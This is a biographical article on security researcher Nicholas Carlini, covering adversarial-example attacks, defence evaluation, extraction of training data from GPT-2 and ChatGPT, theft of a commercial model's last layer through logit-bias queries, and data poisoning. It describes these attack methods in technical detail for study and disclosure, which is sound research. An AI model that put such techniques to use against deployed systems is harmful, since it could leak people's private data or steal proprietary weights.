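# Nicholas Carlini: a research career from Berkeley to Google and Anthropic

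## Berkeley, to 2018: from software security to attacks on neural networks

Nicholas Carlini is an American computer security researcher, best known for breaking the defences of machine learning systems. He trained at the University of California, Berkeley, then worked at Google and, since 2025, at Anthropic, where he again works partly on flaws in ordinary software. Other researchers adopted his attacks as standard tests, and his papers helped persuade them that there is little evidence a defence works until somebody has seriously tried to break it.

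### Adversarial examples, defences and adaptive attacks

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network give the wrong label. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems. In slides for a talk, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defined adversarial examples as "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", which they called correct but hard to formalise. They also gave a less complete definition that is easy to write down: given an input x, find a misclassified input x′ whose distance from x is smaller than some number ε.

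A defence is a change to a model, or to its surroundings, meant to make attacks fail. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) added that the defended network must still be accurate on ordinary test data. Otherwise, a useless network that labels every picture "cat" would qualify, because attacks never change its answer.

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may alter the input. Carlini's Berkeley papers on image classifiers mostly assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. An easier test is to run an attack that predates the defence and report success if the attack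 fails. Both of the main papers below are about the gap between these two kinds of test.

### Early work on software security

According to his personal website, Carlini earned a B.A. in computer science and mathematics from Berkeley in 2013 and a PhD there in 2018. His doctoral adviser, David Wagner, co-authored every Berkeley paper described here. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), Carlini thanked Wagner for mentoring him since his undergraduate years.

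Carlini's first papers were about software security, not machine learning. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reviewed 100 browser extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Carlini and Wagner (2014), in *ROP is Still Dangerous*, broke kBouncer and ROPecker, two recent defences against return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who has corrupted a program's memory strings together fragments of the program's own code. They disguised real attacks so that neither defence detected them. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested control-flow integrity, a defence that confines a running program to a set of permitted jumps. Even under the strictest static version that leaves programs working, powerful attacks were possible in five of six real programs.

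The 2014 and 2015 papers follow the same pattern as the later work. In each, the researchers took a defence that stopped the known attacks, worked out exactly what it checked, and built an attack that passed the check.

Carlini came to machine learning through speech recognition. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) produced audio that people could not understand but that devices interpreted as commands. Their talk slides give the examples of commanding a phone to text a premium-rate number or, some day, to pay somebody $100. The same slides describe the work as "an instance of attacks on Machine Learning". The hidden commands were not adversarial examples, because they did not resemble any innocent original. The speech recognition they targeted also used older statistical techniques. Carlini and Wagner pointed out both limits later that year, and added that adversarial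 examples would matter for speech recognition too because it was moving to neural networks.

That reason for changing subject is technical, and Carlini does not appear to have published a more personal one. In a podcast interview years later, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that breaking defences for image classifiers "is a thing that I, for some reason, enjoy doing". He and Wagner did return to speech, showing in January 2018 that imperceptible noise could make a speech recogniser transcribe whatever the attacker chose, as The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* recounts.

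### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

In 2016 the most promising defence for image classifiers was defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

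The method works on the last step of a classifier. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities. Defensive distillation puts a constant T, the temperature, into that function:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say T = 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A handwritten 7, for example, might get 80% for seven and 20% for one. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these "soft labels", again at T = 100, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is put into use. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly.

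On 19 July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. The same month Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in a three-page paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They took the attack that Papernot's group had used, divided the logits by T before the softmax, and made two other small changes. The modified attack made the network give 96.4% of digit images a wrong label chosen by the attacker, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

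The full treatment followed in August. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out what other researchers now call the Carlini-Wagner attack. They began from the plain statement of the attacker's problem. Given an image x and a target label t, find the smallest change δ such that the network labels x + δ as t, with every pixel still in the valid range from 0 to 1. Optimisation software handles this badly, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. So they replaced the condition on the label with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and added it to the distance:

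minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the change small. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that still succeeds. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, it optimises over a new variable w and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1).

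Most depends on f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates, each with three ways of keeping pixels valid, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had most often suggested. The form they settled on compares logits directly:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and κ is a margin of confidence that the attacker can choose.

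Suppose, for example, that a network gives a picture the logits cat 5, dog 2 and truck 1, and the attacker wants "dog". Cat has the highest logit other than dog, so with κ = 0, f = 5 − 2 = 3. A few small steps bring the logits to cat 4 and dog 3.5, with truck still at 1, and f falls to 0.5. A few more bring them to cat 3.6 and dog 3.8. Dog now leads and f is 0, so only the distance term still counts, and further steps make the change to the picture smaller. With κ = 2, the search would have continued to increase dog's lead until it reached 2.

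A distilled network trained at T = 100 and run at T = 1 produces logits roughly a hundred times larger, so the same picture might score 500 for cat, 200 for dog and 100 for truck. The softmax then gives dog a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer working in 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient, the list of slopes that shows how each pixel affects the result, also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on these probabilities stops. But f is computed on the logits, so it equals 500 − 200 = 300 and its gradient does not vanish. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits in real networks was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

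Their attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with or without distillation. This held for three measures of distance: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest change to any one pixel. Distillation did make the attacks somewhat harder, raising the average Euclidean change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is not trivial, but it is far less protection than the earlier results had suggested. Raising the temperature T did not help, since it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change the new attack needed. In the original experiments on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 had cut attack success from 91% to 0.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they could get any label they chose from an undefended network by flipping only the lowest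 bit of each pixel.

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second way, without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network fools another too. By raising κ, they made images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then fed them to the distilled one. At κ = 40 all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation had again made the attack somewhat harder but had not stopped it. They wrote that they could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing against distilled networks even after they divided the logits by T.

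The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, published the paper in 2017 and gave it the best student paper award. Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution that within about a year Aleksander Madry and his students had simplified the method. They dropped the distance term and searched only a small fixed region around the original image, but kept Carlini's objective and optimiser. Meanwhile, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposals for detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. They defeated all ten by writing new loss functions.

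### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers had learned to test new defences against strong multi-step attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, and several defences seemed to survive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained why in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Anish Athalye, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Carlini contributed equally.

Attacks of this kind use the gradient to search for adversarial examples. If a defence makes the gradient vanish, point the wrong way or change at random, the attack fails and the defence scores well. But the adversarial examples still exist, as close to the original image as before, and an attacker who can find search directions by other means will reach them. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence causes this effect. They found three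 sources of it and a way around each.

Some defences contain a step with no usable slope, which gives "shattered" gradients. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so a small change has no effect and the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Because rounding hardly alters the picture, the stand-in can be the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker uses the slope of f at g(x) as the slope of the whole system at x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The pixel eventually passes 0.75,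 and the classifier then receives 0.8.

Other defences add randomness, for instance by randomly resizing the image, so the gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient from the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. In one case, ten draws per step were enough. A third group of defences passes the image through a long repeated computation, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of a variable that avoids the loop, or use the smooth stand-in again.

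As a case study, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The team left out two defences with provable guarantees and one that claimed security only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. Secondary accounts disagree about the number of defences, which may be partly because these add up to twelve, while the team's conference slides give a total of thirteen defence papers.

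| Defence | Source of obfuscation | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 Euclidean | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
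| Random resizing and padding | random | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 Euclidean | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the image collections differ in difficulty. The most instructive defense is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, in the hope of making the network less linear. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone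 and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy above 30%, so adding the encoding had weakened the defense. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and resisted a strong one poorly.

The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defense had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

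One of the targets, local intrinsic dimensionality, was meant only to characterise and detect adversarial examples, according to its creators, and not to serve as a defence. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time. In theory the defence's principle fails completely, but imperfections in the real system hindered the attack. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of adversarial training, in the version by Madry's group, below what the group had reported. They noted, though, that it is hard to apply at the scale of ImageNet and gives limited protection against kinds of change it has not trained on.

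They also listed warning signs that defenders can check for themselves. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it, and an attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. With no limit on how much the image can change, any attack should succeed 100% of the time. If any of these checks fails, the attack is broken, and its results are not evidence that the defence works. The published evaluation of thermometer encoding had shown such a sign. Images made using a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access and should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

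The paper won a best-paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Carlini, who had by then moved to Google Brain, used the accompanying plenary talk to argue that the field's usual way of evaluating defences was insufficient.

Most of Carlini's thesis, finished that summer, is about attacks. It counts 14 broken defences: distillation, three similar schemes and the ten detectors. The last part describes Carlini's attempt at a defence, a malware classifier that an attacker provably cannot fool by adding harmless behaviour to a malicious program. An ordinary classifier of the same kind caught fewer than 10% of malicious programs once the attacker had inserted three harmless file accesses. The robust classifier resisted such insertions, but it caught only 33% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its guarantee covers only attackers who add behaviour without changing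 the rest of the program.

### Testing defences after 2018

In the short 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner had already written that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and that a designer who sees an attack fail should find out why. In the longer one, they asked designers to attack their defence directly with a powerful method and to prove that high-confidence examples from an unprotected network do not transfer to it. Athalye and colleagues went further and wrote that any proposal must include an attempt at an adaptive attack, because a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defence and its designer has to show that none exists.

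Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises designers never to use the fast gradient sign method as the only attack in an evaluation, since a network can defeat it just because its gradient points the wrong way near the image.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), the share of defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when the same researchers analysed thirteen of the newer defences, they found that better evaluation had not made them truly robust. They broke the defences by properly applying well-known tools, so they judged the remaining problem "methodological rather than technical". The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the effort put into it, and people who have just built a defence have less incentive to break it.

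Carlini's later experience fits that diagnosis. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said it took him an hour or two to break a defence that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had recently published. The defence's softmax was producing gradients of exactly zero, much as the softmax in defensive distillation had eight years before.

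## Google Brain and Google DeepMind, 2018 to 2025: leaked data, stolen models and six awards

Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as a research scientist in 2018. In 2023 Google merged the group with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, and he worked at the combined Google DeepMind until March 2025. He continued to break defences for image classifiers, but most of his prize-winning work from these years concerns other weaknesses. A trained model can leak its training data or details of its own construction, and an attacker can change what a model learns by slipping material into its training data.

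The Berkeley papers mostly assumed a white-box attacker, who can see the model's weights. Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so in his work on leaked data and stolen models Carlini usually assumed only query access, meaning the attacker can send inputs to a model and see its outputs.

### Recovering training data from GPT-2

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers train it to give high probabilities to the text in its training set, and it can do this by memorising the text. In 2020 many researchers assumed that large models did not memorise their training data, because they barely overfit, meaning they predict new text almost as well as their training text. Carlini, Dawn Song of Berkeley and others had already studied memorisation in smaller models by planting artificial "canary"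 strings in the training data. Carlini writes on his website that leakage of training data from large models had remained mostly "something theory people say could happen, because math says so".

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that training text can be extracted from a language model in practice. They attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose error on its training text was only about 10% lower than on other text. That figure is an average, so a model can have memorized some passages word for word even if its error on most of its training text is about the same as on new text. GPT-2 suited the experiment because OpenAI had released the model and had gathered its training text from the public web, so anything the team recovered was already public. But OpenAI had never released the training text as a collection, so the team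 could not use it to design the attack.

They called a string extractable if there is some prompt after which the string is the model's most likely continuation. An extractable string that appears in at most k training documents is "k-eidetic memorised". Small values of k matter most, because reciting a phone number from a single page could harm someone, whereas GPT-2 can recite a common software licence that appears thousands of times on the web without harming anyone. Later researchers largely adopted the definition of extractable text, according to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024).

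The attack began with 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, which GPT-2 generated in three equal batches. The first batch started from an empty prompt. For the second, the team started the softmax temperature at 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens to make the openings more varied. Each passage in the third batch continued five to ten tokens of web text.

The team then had to guess which passages were copies. A natural measure is perplexity:

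perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of ½, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of 1/100, it would be 100. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does much dull text, such as "I love you" repeated many times or the numbers from 1 to 100.

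To filter out the dull text, the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure, such as the perplexity under a smaller version of GPT-2 or the size of the passage after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Endless repetition is easy for GPT-2 to predict and for zlib to compress, whereas a random-looking identifier that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can hardly compress may have been memorised. Among samples generated from an empty prompt, 9 of the 100 candidates chosen by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 of the 100 chosen with zlib.

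The team ranked each of the three batches in six ways and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 resulting lists, 1,800 in all. Four team members searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against the original training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. In the best combination, web prompts ranked with zlib, 67% of the candidates were memorised.

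Much of the text extracted from GPT-2 was news, log files and licences. But 46 passages contained the names of people outside the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number; the researchers got that person's permission before using the example. Another reproduced the usernames from a chat that appeared in only one training document. Given one snippet of code, GPT-2 continued for 1,450 lines, reproducing the whole original file.

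Carlini and his colleagues measured how model size affects memorization using a page in the training data that repeated the same Reddit links many times. The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page. The smallest version, less than a tenth the size, reproduced none of them. When given the first six characters of each link's random identifier as a hint, it reproduced only the link that occurred 359 times.

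The attack collects whatever the model happens to produce, so it cannot fetch a chosen person's details. The 604 confirmed passages are only 0.1% of everything the model generated. The researchers considered that figure a very loose lower bound because they had inspected just 1,800 passages and because what a model reveals depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 correctly gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

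Carlini then led an analysis of how memorisation increases as language models get larger. By early 2023 he and colleagues had shown that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could reproduce pictures from its training data, including photographs of people's faces. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), with Milad Nasr as first author, extended the attack to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had further trained to act as a chat assistant and decline some requests. When told to repeat the word "poem" forever, ChatGPT sometimes output exact copies of web pages from its training data, including personal information. Courts have since referred to some of these studies in disputes over AI and copyright.

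### Stealing the last layer of a commercial model

Model stealing means recovering a model's weights by querying it. At the CRYPTO conference in 2020, Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov presented a method that copied small neural networks layer by layer, starting from the input, to about 30 bits of precision. The method depended on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impractical with a language model because it accepts only whole tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues started with the last layer instead.

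The earlier layers of a language model turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, where h is the model's width. Width tends to grow with the model's total size. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives one score, or logit, per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models, for instance, have 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. The hidden vector therefore determines a list of scores much longer than itself.

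Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. For a hidden vector (a, b), its last layer gives "cat" the score a, "dog" the score b, "car" the score a + b and "tree" the score 2a − b. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (not visible) | cat | dog | car | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
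| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row of scores is the first plus twice the second. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two rows, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The attacker therefore never finds more than two independent rows and concludes that the width is 2. If the width were 3, the third row would almost certainly not have been a mixture of the first two.

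The attacker collects the answers to n prompts in a matrix Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, the number of independent answers, cannot exceed the model's width h, and with enough varied prompts it equals h. In a real model, rounding errors make every answer look slightly independent, so the attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. For Pythia, an open model of width 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, it came at 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 directions at its normal precision.

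The same answers reveal most of W. In the toy case, prompts 1 and 2 gave "cat" the scores 3 and 1 and "dog" the scores 1 and 2. Those pairs are the rows of W multiplied by one unknown 2 × 2 matrix. No attacker can determine that matrix from the outputs alone, because a different W, with matching changes to the earlier layers, would give exactly the same scores.

Commercial services do not show their full scores. OpenAI's programming interface returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens only, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. If the attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, they join the likeliest token, R, in the top five. A log-probability y is the score z minus a term that is the same for every token, so the term cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another:

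zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B

If B is 20 and a token's returned log-probability is 12 higher than R's, the token's original score was 8 below R's. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. The attack needs only the scores relative to R.

OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct. It asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

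| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for models whose last layer the team chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure.

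In a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers wrote that they had found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable.

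The attack recovers only one layer, because its algebra does not work across the nonlinear steps between layers. Carlini and his colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer, but they wanted to show that exact weights could leak from a widely used product. They conceded in their blog post that the field had acquired "somewhat of a bad reputation" because its attacks seemed not to work in practice. Another group, led by Matthew Finlayson, found the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the team's argument that staying silent would not have kept it secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) addressed the theoretical question of whether an efficient algorithm could steal an entire model of a simpler kind, such as the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

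### Poisoned data and differential privacy

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how an attacker could poison, or tamper with, the data used in semi-supervised learning. In this method, developers label a few images and add many unlabelled ones, often scraped from the internet. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions. To make the model classify a particular picture of a dog as a cat, an attacker takes a cat picture from the labelled set and uploads a series of images that gradually blend it into the dog. The model labels the first blend "cat" because it is nearly identical to the cat picture, then the next, and so on until it reaches the dog. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images was enough, whereas a comparable attack on labelled data needed 1%. More accurate training methods were easier to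 poison, so improving accuracy was unlikely to solve the problem. Carlini also proposed two defences that find and remove the poisoned images.

He later showed how an attacker might get such images into a real dataset. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. Carlini and colleagues bought these domains, which gave them control of 0.01% of LAION-400M and of other popular datasets.

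Two more of the prize papers concern differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee against the kind of leak found in GPT-2. A training procedure M has this guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.7 and a negligible δ, including one person's record can at most roughly double the probability of any result. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each example's effect on the model and adding random noise during training, but these steps are easy to implement incorrectly.

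*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) presented a test for such mistakes. The auditor acts as an attacker and tries to tell whether a planted example was used in training. If the auditor succeeds more often than ε and δ allow, the code has a bug. Earlier audits needed thousands of training runs because the guarantee concerns very rare outcomes. Nasr and colleagues needed only two runs because they used the known bell-curve shape of the noise to infer the rare outcomes from common ones. Their audit caught bugs that earlier ones had missed, but its estimates are precise only if the auditor sees every update to the model during training. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, working without Carlini, later cut the number of runs to one in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*.

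In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticised the popular practice of training a model on public web data without protection and applying differential privacy only to the final stage. This practice greatly improves accuracy. Models trained privately from scratch reached only about 39% on the ImageNet photographs, even with a weak guarantee of ε = 8, while models first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. The three objected that web data can itself be sensitive, and that a model sold as "private" may still reproduce it. They also doubted that the usual tests show how well the method works on private data. Researchers often use CIFAR-10 as the "private" data and ImageNet as the "public" data, but every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. A good score is therefore weak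 evidence that the method would work on medical records, which resemble nothing in the public data. Finally, the largest models do not fit on a phone, so people have to send their private data to somebody else's computer to use them.

### The awards and the co-authors

Carlini's website counts six best-paper awards at three conferences. The first two were for Berkeley work.

| Year | Venue | Prize | Paper | First author |
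|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Best Student Paper Award | *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | Nicholas Carlini |
| 2018 | ICML | Best Paper Award | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | Anish Athalye |
| 2021 | USENIX Security | Distinguished Paper Award | *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* | Nicholas Carlini (sole author) |
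| 2023 | USENIX Security | Distinguished Paper Award | *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | Milad Nasr |
| 2024 | ICML | Best Paper Award | *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* | Nicholas Carlini |
| 2024 | ICML | Best Paper Award | *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* | Florian Tramèr (reverse alphabetical order) |

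The GPT-2 paper, which Carlini presented at USENIX Security in 2021, is not among them. The poisoning paper also won second prize in that year's Internet Defense Prize. Outside research, Carlini won Best of Show at the 2020 International Obfuscated C Code Contest with a tic-tac-toe game written as a single call to printf, C's function for printing text.

Florian Tramèr, who was at Stanford in 2020 and later at ETH Zurich, co-wrote the GPT-2, auditing, pretraining and model-stealing papers. He, Carlini and Ariel Herbert-Voss wrote the GPT-2 paper's code for generating and checking the candidates. The pretraining paper lists its authors in reverse alphabetical order, so Tramèr's being listed first does not show that he led it.

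Matthew Jagielski worked on extracting training data from GPT-2 while at Northeastern University, then joined Google, where he worked on auditing and model stealing. In 2020 he was first author of *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, another paper on model stealing. Its co-authors included Carlini and Nicolas Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini had broken four years earlier.

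Milad Nasr led the auditing paper and the extraction of data from ChatGPT. He and Thomas Steinke, who also worked on the auditing paper, contributed to the model-stealing paper. Katherine Lee of Google and Eric Wallace worked on both the GPT-2 and model-stealing papers, and Wallace moved from Berkeley to OpenAI between the two. Andreas Terzis of Google is the last-named author of the auditing paper and commented on early drafts of the GPT-2 and model-stealing papers.

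Carlini also kept working with David Wagner. In 2020 they and Steven Chen, the first author, proposed a defence that detects an attacker from the pattern of successive queries. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues considered using the same idea to protect against model stealing, but warned that attackers can often beat such defences.

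## Leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, March 2025

On 5 March 2025 Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He explained the decision in a public letter, *Career Update* (2025). He had shortened it from a document written for his colleagues and added a part about his plans. The letter is the main evidence for why he left, and it gives only his side.

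### The dispute over publication

Carlini called the position he took at Google Brain in 2018 a dream job because it let him work in the open on the problems he thought most important. Since then Brain had merged into DeepMind, and he no longer believed that DeepMind's leadership supported high-impact research on security and privacy. Getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He expected this to surprise outsiders, who could see that he was publishing plenty. He wrote that he had managed this only by being willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

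Carlini's complaint was based on two beliefs about publication. He thought research on security and on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time and researchers have to learn from one another. He also thought scientific papers should report results to scientists, without publicity or lawyerly hedging. He added that this requires accepting that the truth may differ from what one wishes were true. He did not say whether anyone at DeepMind had asked him to soften a finding.

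He blamed only the leadership. He wrote that his colleagues and day-to-day managers had supported him in every way possible. He had given people inside Google a fuller account, with suggestions for improving the approval process, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing the details. He therefore named no delayed or blocked papers in the letter, so outsiders cannot judge whether DeepMind had a good reason in any particular case.

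DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. Four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing, as Investing.com relayed in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

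The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had in some cases blocked papers that exposed vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems, because it did not want to seem hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models in particular. Carlini had co-written two prominent papers of this sort at Google, one on extracting training data from ChatGPT and one on stealing the last layer of OpenAI's models. Both were published, and he has not said whether the leadership resisted either.

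DeepMind defended the changes, telling the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It said it still shared a great deal with academic researchers, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily, like Carlini, dates the change to the 2023 merger. This makes the general complaint more credible, though it may not be fully independent support, since the scientists were anonymous and Carlini could have been one of them.

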